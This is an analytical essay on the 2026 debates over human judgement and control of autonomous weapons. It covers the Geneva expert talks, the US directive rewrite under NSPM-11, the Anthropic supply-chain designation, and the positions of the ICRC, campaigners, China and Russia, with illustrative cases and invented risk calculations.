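The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In August, a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked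 the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The litigation concerned the government's powers over a supplier, so the rulings do not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

President Trump ordered the directive rewritten on 5 June, between the dispute and those rulings. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also calls for contracts or other means to prevent companies from disabling an AI system on which American forces depend, or from materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these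 policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the "compressed" timetable. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary would manipulate the weapons into hitting friendly forces or civilians. That question is difficult for any theory based on the commander's intent, because a manipulated weapon can follow its instructions exactly and still strike the wrong target.

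The 90 days ended on 3 September, while the experts were meeting in Geneva. By late September the government had not published a new version, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, citing the *Washington Post*.

The memorandum's language on control is stronger than American diplomats would accept abroad. It requires that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives, which is close to indirect control. Controllability means that people can watch how a system behaves and what results, and can "take corrective action" when necessary. A munition that searches for two hours with no radio link would have trouble meeting that definition unless its own software did the monitoring, which the memorandum does not rule out.

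Yet in September American diplomats reportedly helped to remove the word "reliable" from the UN text. The two positions are compatible if the United States accepts reliability as a policy it can define and revise but rejects it as an international standard. According to the UN transcript, the chair of the talks had acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not think such terms were agreed under IHL or that states interpreted them the same way.

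### How the five states argued in September 2026

A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, arguing that existing law already covered these weapons. It formally asked at least six governments to support its view of the draft.

Even so, the American delegation accepted on 1 September that the rules on attacks require forces to take three measures whenever they use an autonomous weapon. They must use it within a responsible chain of command, assess its anticipated effects, including the civilian deaths and damage they expect, and take steps to limit civilian harm. Feasibility affects how thorough each measure can be, so a crew under attack may have only moments for its assessment, but all three are still required. The delegation would require later intervention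 only where feasible and legally necessary.

Israel would require less. Its delegate said that people may exercise judgement through the design of the system, its operating parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. He therefore objected to pairing judgement with control in a single phrase, and to the chair's wording that people must "determine" that an attack will comply with the law. He said that IHL contains no such requirement and that the text should specify the legal outcome without prescribing the process. According to the United Nations transcript, his alternative allowed both direct and indirect control, on the single condition that the use of the weapon "will comply with applicable IHL".

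That alternative is nearly circular. The paragraph was meant to explain what people must do so that the weapon complies with IHL, but under the Israeli wording they have done it if the weapon complies. The alternative also fits poorly with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. That article covers precautions in attack and specifies what those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify beforehand. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to the treaty, but the American delegation still said that assessing the effects is always necessary.

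The United Kingdom proposed the most developed structure. The law addresses a person, whom the British delegate called the "legal agent", who judges the expected effects and the military advantage and then carries out that judgement through "measures of control". These measures can apply to the weapon itself or to how and in what surroundings it is used. They can come at any stage of the weapon's life, and the delegate warned that focusing on responsibility at one point could leave out an important category of governance. For example, a fault in a target profile is easier to correct in a laboratory than when the weapon is in flight.

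Japan supported the link between judgement and measures of control, and France found the idea promising. Belgium's delegate replied that control cannot be a merely technical or procedural function detached from meaningful human judgement. He also worried that, under the draft, the person who authorises a weapon to change its own mission substantially might be an employee of the manufacturer with no part in the operation. The British approach needs to address this concern, because if control is spread across the whole life of a weapon, many people each exercise part of it and possibly none of them has judged the actual attack.

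Australia's delegate said that exercising control and human judgement is a way to comply with IHL, not a distinct legal obligation. The measures a force needs therefore depend on the circumstances, and Australia would not support wording that required the listed measures in every case.

On 4 September, hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate denied that control was a new standard. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate also said that each "must" in the report binds a state only to the extent of that state's existing obligations, and noted that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I. Türkiye's acceptance of the wording should not be taken as agreement that it reflects settled customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. On this reading, the same sentence about human control may place different obligations on two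 armies fighting together.

### A rule of its own or a means of obeying the law

These states deny that international law contains a separate rule requiring human control, which a state could break even while obeying every other rule, though none denies that human involvement matters. Many of their critics agree that there is no such separate rule. Denmark's delegate said that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement if the force is to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Even the ICRC, which wants far stricter limits, derives its demand for control over a weapon's effects from existing law and does not call it a new standard.

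Calling human control a means of complying with IHL establishes less than Australia and Türkiye suggest, because a means can be indispensable rather than one option among several. Egypt proposed a sentence stating that human judgement and control "is required" throughout the life cycle to ensure compliance with IHL. Its delegate said that the wording made control mandatory while presenting it as the instrument through which states fulfil their obligations. Czechia's delegate instead spoke of a means through which states "may" achieve compliance in particular circumstances, according to the United Nations transcript.

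The difference would show in an attack that turned out well by luck. Suppose an officer launches a munition without checking the area or considering who might be there, and it happens to destroy an enemy radar and harm nobody else. If human control is a separate rule, the officer has broken it. Under the Danish or American view, the officer has probably broken the existing rules on precautions, which required an assessment that nobody made. Under the Israeli wording, which focuses on outcomes, it is hard to say what the officer did wrong. In this example, the American reading requires nearly as much as a separate rule would, and the Israeli wording differs from both.

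Norway's delegate gave three reasons for keeping human control central. First, armed forces can now hand machines more and more of the tasks that people used to perform, which risks reducing the human presence in the use of force. Using the phrase affirms that people keep the central role. Second, people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts, above all when judging distinction, proportionality and precautions. Third, people must be able to apply those judgements by directing and limiting the weapon so that its operation and effects remain consistent with what the command chain intended.

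Most states in the American camp could accept the second reason. Czechia, which agreed with them that control is not a new standard, added that nobody may hand the legal judgement to another autonomous system. The first reason is not an obvious obstacle either, though it is partly ethical and goes beyond legal compliance. The views differ on the third reason, because Norway wants a weapon on which a person's judgement takes effect, whereas the American emphasis is on whether the person acted properly.

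The United States proposed that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan's delegate welcomed the thought but asked what "giving effect" meant. If it means that personnel act with care and diligence, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A careful commander with an uncontrollable weapon would meet the standard of conduct but lack the capacity to control the weapon.

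The American side has a partial answer. A commander who launches a weapon knowing it is uncontrollable is hardly acting with care, and testing exists to find out beforehand whether a weapon can be controlled. The answer depends on the tests being good and on the commander knowing the results. If a weapon fails in a way no test revealed, everybody may have acted diligently although nobody could limit what it did. Sri Lanka's delegate raised a related worry, that if control is purely technical, it becomes exceptionally difficult to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure, because liability for war crimes depends on what the person knew and intended.

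Ireland's delegate objected that the text would lose its added value and merely restate IHL if it reversed the order of judgement and control and also turned the practical measures into illustrations. In Ireland's view, the convention exists because general principles need elaborating when new means of warfare appear. Belgium's delegate made the same point.

The states that consider existing law sufficient may not see restating it as a failure. American officials told the group in 2020 that existing law was a "robust and coherent framework", and that a treaty written amid rapid technical change might soon be obsolete. They preferred to compile good practices. Restating a rule for a new kind of weapon can also be useful, and the three American measures do give an officer some guidance. But they add little to existing law on how large an area or how long a search is acceptable. Ireland's charge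 is fair against the Israeli wording but only partly fair against the American wording.

### Applied to the three cases

The *ship-defence case* suits this reading best. The crew exercises its judgement when it switches the system to automatic, based on the threat, the other traffic in the area and its training. Singapore's delegate argued that in air defence a person could not meaningfully intervene in the seconds available. Czechia added that a system facing many incoming threats may need to fire many times in a short period, so the number of shots is a poor guide to whether its use is lawful. The Pentagon's directive exempts such supervised systems from senior review. However, if the crew leaves the system on automatic after the threat has passed and a friendly aircraft approaches, the original decision no longer covers the situation.

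In the *search case* the commander can satisfy the American reading before launch. This would require good reason to believe that the radars in the area are the enemy's, an assessment of the civilians likely to be near them, a munition that has passed realistic tests, and limits on time and area that match that knowledge. Under the directive, this weapon would need both senior reviews because it attacks on its own, unsupervised. But the reading sets no point at which 400 square kilometres or two hours becomes too much. A commander with fresh reconnaissance of an empty desert and one with week-old maps of a populated valley could both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The second claim is much weaker, but the directive contains no numerical limit that would rule it out.

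The American theory is more demanding in the *approval case* than its critics tend to assume. An officer who approves a nomination every 20 seconds has full control over each strike but perhaps exercises very little judgement, and so closely resembles the button-presser in the 2018 paper. By that paper's reasoning, this officer should cause more concern than the ship's crew.

However, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how much it does by itself, although the theory behind the directive is about how well the person judges. If software finds and ranks the targets but an operator decides which ones to engage, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous and exempts it from the review. The general standard of appropriate judgement still applies, but no senior official has to check whether 20 seconds is enough to meet it. If the software is separate from the weapon, the directive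 may not cover the software at all.

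## Required limits on the weapon and its use: the Red Cross and campaigners

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees with American officials that the law does not require anybody to steer a weapon in flight. But the ICRC argues that if nobody steers it, people must make sure beforehand that its strikes will be lawful, which they can do only by strictly limiting the weapon and its use. Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots want most of the same limits, partly for different reasons.

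### Control over effects

On 1 September 2026 the ICRC's delegate told the experts in Geneva that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the delegate derived this from existing rules, which require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. An artillery crew can do all three with an ordinary shell, and can choose a smaller one if there are houses nearby.

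The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, explains why the user of an autonomous weapon has a harder task. The user must judge by the moment of activation whether the attack is lawful, without knowing what will trigger a strike. They must therefore assess every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes during that time.

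An officer who aims a missile at one radar has to assess one strike. In the search case, the commander has to consider everything within 400 square kilometres that might match the target profile at any point in two hours. The number of possible strikes grows with the area, the time and how broad the profile is. The ICRC concludes that nobody can assess them properly without first reducing that number.

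Under the ICRC's strict wording of this duty, users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. No commander could meet that standard if it were taken literally, since every weapon sometimes malfunctions. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks users to predict effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is workable but doesn't specify how much certainty is reasonable.

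In their 2020 study for SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin and colleagues described three kinds of control measure: limits on the weapon, such as on its targets and running time; control of the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out; and interaction between people and the machine, such as supervision. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that draw on all three. It also still uses the campaigners' phrase, and in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

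Opponents often object, with some justification, that the ICRC presents new law as old. The ICRC holds that the duty to control effects already exists, but it describes the specific prohibitions and restrictions as additional to existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, it said that states may need to go "beyond existing IHL". A state could therefore accept the duty but reject specific prohibitions or restrictions.

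### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it compares using an unpredictable weapon to "blind firing". It connects this prohibition to two existing rules. The law bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning they cannot be directed at a specific military objective or their effects cannot be limited as the law requires. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, even with an otherwise acceptable weapon. For example, a weapon may reliably recognise a type of troop carrier in empty desert, but an officer who activates the same weapon near a road where civilian vehicles could be expected to set it off has launched an indiscriminate attack.

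The ICRC's main concern is software that keeps learning after activation, because the weapon may then behave differently from the version that lawyers reviewed and engineers tested. Swarms raise a similar problem when drones interact in ways that nobody directly programmed. In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) added that AI makes weapons much less predictable, particularly when it is non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

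The position paper is less clear about ordinary machine learning. In one passage the ICRC objects to systems whose functioning can change after an attack begins, but its final recommendations give weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as an example of those likely to have unpredictable effects. The second description is far broader, because it includes programs that don't change during an attack. Engineers can train an image-recognition program, freeze it and test it for months before loading it onto a drone, though it may still fail on a scene unlike those in its training data. It is unclear whether the ban would cover such programs, which many new weapons are likely to use.

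The requirement to "explain" also needs more defence than the ICRC gives it. A commander can predict a well-tested weapon's behaviour statistically without being able to say why it classified a particular object as a radar. Following the rules on attacks depends mostly on prediction. Explanation helps mainly in situations that no test covered, because people who know what a system responds to can guess how it might fail there.

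### People as targets

The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on conduct and intent, which sensors capture poorly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts. It is unlawful to attack a thief who only wants to sell the weapons, even though the two may look exactly alike.

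Soldiers present a related difficulty, because the law protects them once they surrender or can no longer defend themselves. There is no single agreed way to surrender, and some states regard a white flag as a sign of surrender while others regard it as a request to talk. A soldier putting a rifle down may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. A large swarm of autonomous weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might leave no survivors, and the ICRC thinks its use could violate the ban on giving "no quarter".

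A supporter of such weapons could reply that frightened soldiers make these mistakes too, and that software might one day make fewer. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, but it doesn't say that every use would be unlawful. The case for a complete ban therefore also depends on ethics and on what would happen once the weapons existed. In its working paper, the ICRC warned that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

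The ICRC's proposed paragraph would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and those whose target profile represents a person. The paragraph would not ban a munition that recognises tanks, even though it could kill the crew. States made the same distinction in 1997, when they banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

### Limits on the remaining weapons

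For autonomous weapons that attack only objects and behave predictably enough, the ICRC proposes a combination of restrictions:

- Users attack only objects that are military by nature.
- They limit how long the weapon operates and over what area.
- They limit the scale of its use, including the number of engagements.
- They use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person can supervise it effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

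The restriction on targets excludes objects that are military only because of their location, their use or the enemy's intended use of them, such as a bus temporarily carrying soldiers. The ICRC also expects fewer mistakes with objects that are military by nature. A weapon that responds to the sound and shape of a certain submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that targets utility trucks carrying soldiers may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

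The ICRC argues that these limits are workable because armed forces already observe most of them. Armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, away from civilians and under human supervision. This practice is good evidence that the limits suit existing weapons, but weaker evidence that states will accept them for new ones, because some armed forces want loitering munitions and swarms to attack other targets in other places.

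Another ICRC argument would constrain commanders even without a new treaty. Under the rules on precautions, a commander cannot excuse a failure to protect civilians by saying that the chosen weapon made protection impossible. If the commander could feasibly have used a different weapon that let an operator check the target, the law may have required using that weapon. In the search case, a commander who also has a drone with a working video link would need a good reason to launch the munition instead.

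The ICRC does not suggest a maximum area or duration. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions shows that states can agree on numbers. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition detects and engages a single target object and can destroy itself. Without such numbers, the ICRC's limits on area and duration leave nearly as much to the commander as the American reading does. Its rules on people, types of target and the presence of civilians settle far more cases than these limits do.

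States would probably find the rule about civilians the hardest to accept, since few battlefields on land are empty of civilian objects. In August 2026, the ICRC asked the experts to add paragraphs only on people and on objects that are military by nature. For the rest, including the rule about civilians, it referred readers to the position paper.

### The search case in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the limits on area, time and targets achieve. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that every 100 square kilometres contain three civilian objects that resemble the enemy's radars, such as weather radars, and that the weapon has a 1 per cent chance per hour of mistaking each one for a target. Suppose also that it can strike repeatedly. The expected number of mistaken attacks, meaning the average over many such missions, is:

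number of look-alikes in the area × chance of a mistake per hour × hours

The commander's 400 square kilometres contain 12 look-alikes, so the expected number of mistaken attacks over two hours is 12 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.24, or roughly one in every four missions. Searching only 100 square kilometres for one hour reduces that number by a factor of eight, to 3 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.03, or one in about 33 missions.

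The type of target can matter much more. If the weapon searches for trucks and there are 300 similar civilian trucks per 100 square kilometres, it would make an expected 24 mistakes on the original mission.

| Invented mission | Civilian look-alikes | Hours | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radars, 400 km² | 12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Radars, 100 km² | 3 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Trucks, 400 km² | 1,200 | 2 | 24 |

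Smaller missions do not reduce the expected number of mistakes if the commander flies enough of them to cover the same area for the same time. Eight one-hour missions over 100 square kilometres each can cover the whole area for two hours, and the expected number of mistakes is again 0.24. But somebody can look at fresh reconnaissance before each launch and cancel the missions that now seem too dangerous.

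A cap on the number of engagements adds nothing for the loitering munition in the search case, which can dive only once. For a weapon that can strike repeatedly, the cap's value depends on whether the weapon's mistakes are independent of one another. If they are, the larger radar mission has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one mistake, and more than one is rare. A cap of one attack then reduces the expected number of mistakes only slightly, from 0.24 to 0.21.

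Suppose instead that the weapon normally makes no mistakes, but has a 2 per cent chance of a software fault that makes it treat all 12 look-alikes as targets. The expected number of civilian installations destroyed is still 0.24 (2 per cent of 12), but a mission with the fault destroys all 12. A cap of one limits the damage to one installation and reduces the expected number to 0.02. A cap is therefore most useful against faults that repeat themselves, which are a particular danger with software because every copy contains the same error.

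Norway's delegate wanted a cap for a related reason. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate argued that making people reauthorise the weapon after a certain number of engagements would keep its actions in line with the commander's intent. Egypt's delegate called the cap one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Italy's delegate doubted that it was an effective control and thought it might lead to a proliferation of systems. This objection has some merit if the cap applies to each machine, because a commander could launch 12 single-shot munitions instead of one weapon that fires 12 times. A cap on the whole operation would avoid this problem.

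The calculation counts only attacks on the wrong object, so it leaves out an attack on a correctly identified radar with a school bus beside it. Its inputs are hard to know, particularly the chance of a mistake, which the enemy will try to raise by deception. It treats the look-alikes as fixed, although people and vehicles move. It also leaves out the military disadvantage of a narrow search, which may miss the radar and leave friendly aircraft exposed.

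The law also does not specify an acceptable number of expected mistakes, so the smaller mission may still be unlawful even with only 0.03 expected. The ICRC's proposed rule on civilians would bar the commander from launching the weapon among the 12 look-alikes, whatever the expected number of mistakes, because they are civilian objects.

### Where the campaigners go further

On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, told states which parts of the July draft to keep. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she asked for oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on scale, targets, time, space and engagements, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and assurances that "only a human" can change its targets and mission. The ICRC supports similar measures, but Human Rights Watch also wants the text to refer to human rights law,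 which also applies outside armed conflict.

Stop Killer Robots puts more emphasis on what users know. Its *Statement on Box V* called users' functional understanding of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control. A commander should know, for instance, that a munition that homes in on radar signals cannot detect people standing beside the radar, but does not have to read the code. The coalition also argued that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it. The ICRC deliberately left accountability out of its position paper.

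Stop Killer Robots is more sceptical of testing than most governments. Its March 2026 statement, *Box IV*, accepts that realistic simulations can give some indication of how simple, deterministic weapons will behave. But the coalition holds that engineers could not reliably test more complex systems this way, and that many of these could never be under meaningful human control. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might exclude many of the same systems. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on targeting people, because a system may misjudge some groups more often than others. It believes developers can reduce this algorithmic bias but cannot eliminate it.

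The campaigners differ most from the ICRC's legal argument on why control matters. If engineers built a weapon that could tell fighters from civilians and recognise surrender better than any soldier, the ICRC's argument from the risk of unlawful attacks would lose much of its force, although the ICRC also has ethical objections to such weapons. Stop Killer Robots would object almost as strongly as before, because it rejects the automation of killing itself. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warned that the talks had focused so heavily on legal compliance that states risked downplaying the broader importance of human control. The coalition has a point, since a state that values human control only as a means of complying with the law has no reason to keep it where a machine complies better.

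The coalition also rejects the American idea of "appropriate levels" of judgement. Its delegate told the September meeting that the level of control should always be sufficient and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. This prevents a commander from claiming that a difficult operation calls for less control. But "sufficient" is no more precise than "appropriate" without specifying what the control must be sufficient to do. For the ICRC, it must be sufficient to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects.

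### Duties or examples

In September 2026 the experts argued at length about whether states would have to take the listed measures or could choose among them. Under the rolling text of 18 December 2025, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through the measures. When the chair presented his additional suggestions on 1 September, the measures were in paragraph 38, which used neither "must" nor "should" and stated only what the measures "include inter alia" (among other things).

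Egypt's delegate objected that this sentence no longer specified who had to act. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate wanted it to name states and to use "shall" or "should ensure", because otherwise states could treat the measures as aspirations. Bangladesh's delegate warned that phrases such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options. Pakistan's delegate said states could not choose among the measures "according to convenience", and preferred mandatory wording. Failing that, the delegate would keep the chair's sentence so that the measures did not become expressly optional.

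Israel wanted the measures to be expressly optional. Its delegate proposed that they "can include, where appropriate, the following", and regarded the list as practical tools for particular circumstances. Canada's delegate said the measures were not existing obligations and that a state need not apply them all together. Australia said they do not always apply. India's delegate thought a state might use one or two of them, and South Korea, France and Czechia also opposed a fixed checklist.

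The ICRC's delegate replied that all the measures were necessary, although their details would vary. The delegate pointed out that the measures were already very general and set no maximum area or duration. Two of them required only that people be able to do something, such as limit the weapon's effects, not that they always do it.

This reply is more convincing for some measures than for others. It is hard to imagine a lawful attack in which nobody has limited the weapon's targets, area or time, so a duty to set some limit would barely restrict a careful commander. The reply is less convincing for deactivation. India's delegate noted that people cannot always deactivate a weapon in time, and the ICRC itself accepts self-destruction where intervention is not feasible. A cap on engagements also suits some weapons much better than others. The experts could have decided measure by measure, and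 the American delegation came close to this by naming three measures as always necessary and treating others as dependent on feasibility.

Norway's delegate liked the chair's wording because it did not say whether the measures were mandatory or optional. This ambiguity made the wording easier to agree on but of little use as guidance for an officer. Even mandatory wording would not have bound anyone immediately, since the experts were drafting elements for an instrument that did not yet exist.

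Under the chair's suggested measure on changes to the mission, a weapon could not substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human carried out or authorised the change. Belgium's delegate worried that "a human" could include an employee of the manufacturer, and wanted to specify "a human operating the system".

Belgium identified a real gap, but its solution is a little too narrow because the right person may be a commander who is not operating the weapon. The Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security and Utrecht University suggested a better phrase for the neighbouring paragraph on human judgement, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which is established legal language and would exclude the employee. Israel proposed dropping the requirement for human authorisation and forbidding only modifications that would violate IHL. The weapon could then change its own mission without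 anyone having to check beforehand whether the new one was lawful.

By the last day of the session, this measure had become paragraph 36(d). Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that the paragraph did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters that a human had authorised earlier, for example to protect itself. The United Nations transcript records no objection from other delegations at that point.

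### The ship-defence and approval cases

The *ship-defence case* meets nearly all the ICRC's conditions. The incoming missiles are military by nature, the system covers a small area around the ship, and the crew is watching and can switch it off. The ICRC cites such systems as examples of restraint already in practice. A limit on duration would also address the risk that the crew forgets to switch the system back to manual after the threat has passed. The crew would still have to check for civilian ships and aircraft before activating the system, and the ICRC's rule on civilians could prevent its use in a busy strait.

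A cap on engagements makes the least sense for a ship's missile defences. If the crew sets the cap at ten and the enemy fires eleven missiles, the system stops with one missile still incoming, and nobody has time to authorise another shot. The crew could set a very high cap, but that would add little protection for civilians.

The ICRC's limits mostly do not apply to the *approval case*. The officer knows which target the strike will hit, and roughly when and where, so the uncertainty that justifies the limits is much smaller. The ICRC's position paper also excludes software that only helps people decide. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* treatss these decision-support systems as another part of military AI, and the ICRC holds that IHL applies to them as well. But the proposed ban on targeting people would not apply, even if every nominated target were a person.

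This result is awkward because the ICRC's argument against putting people into target profiles also applies to the software. If no program can reliably tell a thief who helps the enemy from one who wants money, having an officer look at the result for 20 seconds does not make the program reliable. The ICRC would answer that the officer must make the legal judgement personally and may not adopt the software's. Stop Killer Robots identifies the main obstacle to this as automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and calls it a threat to meaningful human control. Limits on area, duration and engagements do not reduce this bias.

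## Defining the weapon so that little or much falls under the rule: China, Russia and the UN characterisation

A state can strongly support a requirement of human control and still exempt nearly all its weapons if the definition of the weapons covered is narrow enough. China has proposed a very narrow definition. Russia has also asked for a narrower one, but relies more on letting each state decide what control means. In September 2026 the experts in Geneva agreed on a fairly broad description, with one exception that could exclude many weapons.

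### China's five features

In April 2018 China's delegation told campaigners that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing or producing them, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). How much such a ban would cover depends on what counts as one of these weapons. In a position paper that year, which Lawfare quotes, China listed five features. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) repeats them with small changes:

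- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its functions beyond what people expect.

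The 2022 paper suggests a treaty banning weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Lawfare calls the 2018 version very narrow, with many exclusions, and *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls it "somewhat narrow", which understates it. Critics object that hardly anybody plans to build a weapon like this. A weapon would fall outside the definition if it had an off switch or if its software were frozen before launch. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks regardless of the target, since it would endanger their own troops. The law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so the treaty would prohibit almost nothing that is lawful today.

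In 2018, China used the five features to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, but its 2022 paper used them to describe only the "unacceptable" ones. China would regulate the "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

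China also argues against a broader ban. It says that a weapon that autonomously performs one link of the "killing chain", such as observation, does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful uses of the same technology. China's model is the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before such lasers had come into wide use. That protocol shows that a ban on a narrow class of weapons can be worthwhile, but armies might have wanted blinding lasers, and they mostly wouldn't want a weapon with all five features.

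The rules for the acceptable class would matter far more. Taken literally, the requirement that people can suspend a weapon at any time is stricter than the position of the ICRC, which accepts self-destruction where nobody can intervene. If nobody can call back the munition in the search case, it fails this requirement, but it is not in the unacceptable class either, because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Many of the weapons in dispute fall into this gap between China's two classes. Each country would also choose its own measures for the acceptable class, "based on their own national situation". The proposal would therefore ban almost no weapons internationally and leave the rest to national discretion.

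### Human control without limits on time or area

In Geneva on 1 September 2026, China's delegate said that human control should be a core element of the paragraph on the human role, and that judgement is already part of people's control over a weapon. But according to the automatic United Nations transcript, the delegate objected to much of the detail, calling references to the scale, duration and area of an operation "quite limiting". The delegate argued that whether a use is lawful depends on principles such as distinction, which forces can satisfy in different ways in different battles. China would have kept only the reference to types of targets.

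China also proposed that developers build in "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" only "as needed", because some small weapons switch themselves off when they lose their connection. This is considerably weaker than the 2022 demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

The legal argument is correct in that no fixed number of hours separates a lawful search from an unlawful one, but the draft contained no such number. It mentioned duration and area only as things that people should be able to limit. With China's deletions, the text would have made human control central but given the commander in the search case no guidance on how long or how widely the munition may search.

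The day before, China's delegate had said that too narrow a definition would leave loopholes and too broad a definition would hold back technology. This matches China's *Working paper* (2025), which calls for a balance between legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns. China wanted to leave out weapons that have existed for a long time, and it proposed two changes. One would have specified that autonomous weapons are designed to kill people. The other would have deleted a sentence under which a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human has set its target profile. China feared that this sentence might cover ordinary missiles.

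The first change would have greatly narrowed the class, limiting it to weapons built to attack people. A munition built to destroy radars, for example, is not designed to kill people, although it may well kill the radar's crew. Norway's delegate pointed out that the same is true of most weapons and added that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove".

### Russia: existing law and each state's own methods

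Russia's position on new law has barely changed. In April 2018 it was one of five states that explicitly rejected negotiations, along with France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. France has since changed its position, and in August 2026 it joined a statement, read out by Brazil, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The following week Russia's delegate told the preparatory talks for the review conference that international law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and thought that such weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war.

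Russia supports human control, but would leave its "specific forms and methods" to states. A state could then count testing, programming or the choice of mission as control, and would not need an operator directing the weapon. The United States also accepts indirect control, but its delegation named three measures that forces must always take, while Russia's delegate named none. China's approach leaves few weapons for an international rule to govern, whereas Russia's could cover every weapon because each state would decide what the rule requires.

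The word "preventive" is also out of date. Panama's delegate told the experts that the talks had begun as a preventive measure but that armed forces now use these weapons. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, Russia's forces are among those using them.

Reaching Critical Will lists a Russian paper from 2018 on a working definition, and Russia was still negotiating the wording in 2026, although it wants no new rules. Its delegate wanted the characterisation to include "causing death to a person", arguing that the group's mandate covers lethal weapons, not damage to infrastructure alone. Norway replied that nobody would then know whether a weapon fell under the characterisation until somebody had fired it, which would make the definition useless for rules on design or testing.

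On another point, Russia wanted a broader definition. It asked that a weapon count as one system even if its parts are in separate units, for instance with target selection in one place and the launcher in another.

### The UN characterisation, step by step

As delegates read it out on 31 August, the general description that opens paragraph 25 of the experts' report covered one or more weapons joined to other technical parts, if the combined system could identify, select and engage a target without needing an operator to intervene. The system had to be able to do all three, which Norway's delegate called a big concession because identification had earlier been an alternative to the other two.

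Under subparagraph (a), a weapon is not excluded from the class merely because someone designed or programmed it, or otherwise set a range of potential targets or their characteristics. It is excluded when the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. This exclusion was not in the rolling text of 18 December 2025, which stated only that a weapon stays in the class when an operator sets the parameters of its targets. The chair suggested a form of the exclusion in March and put it into the version of 5 June, which Norway described as "a marked step back".

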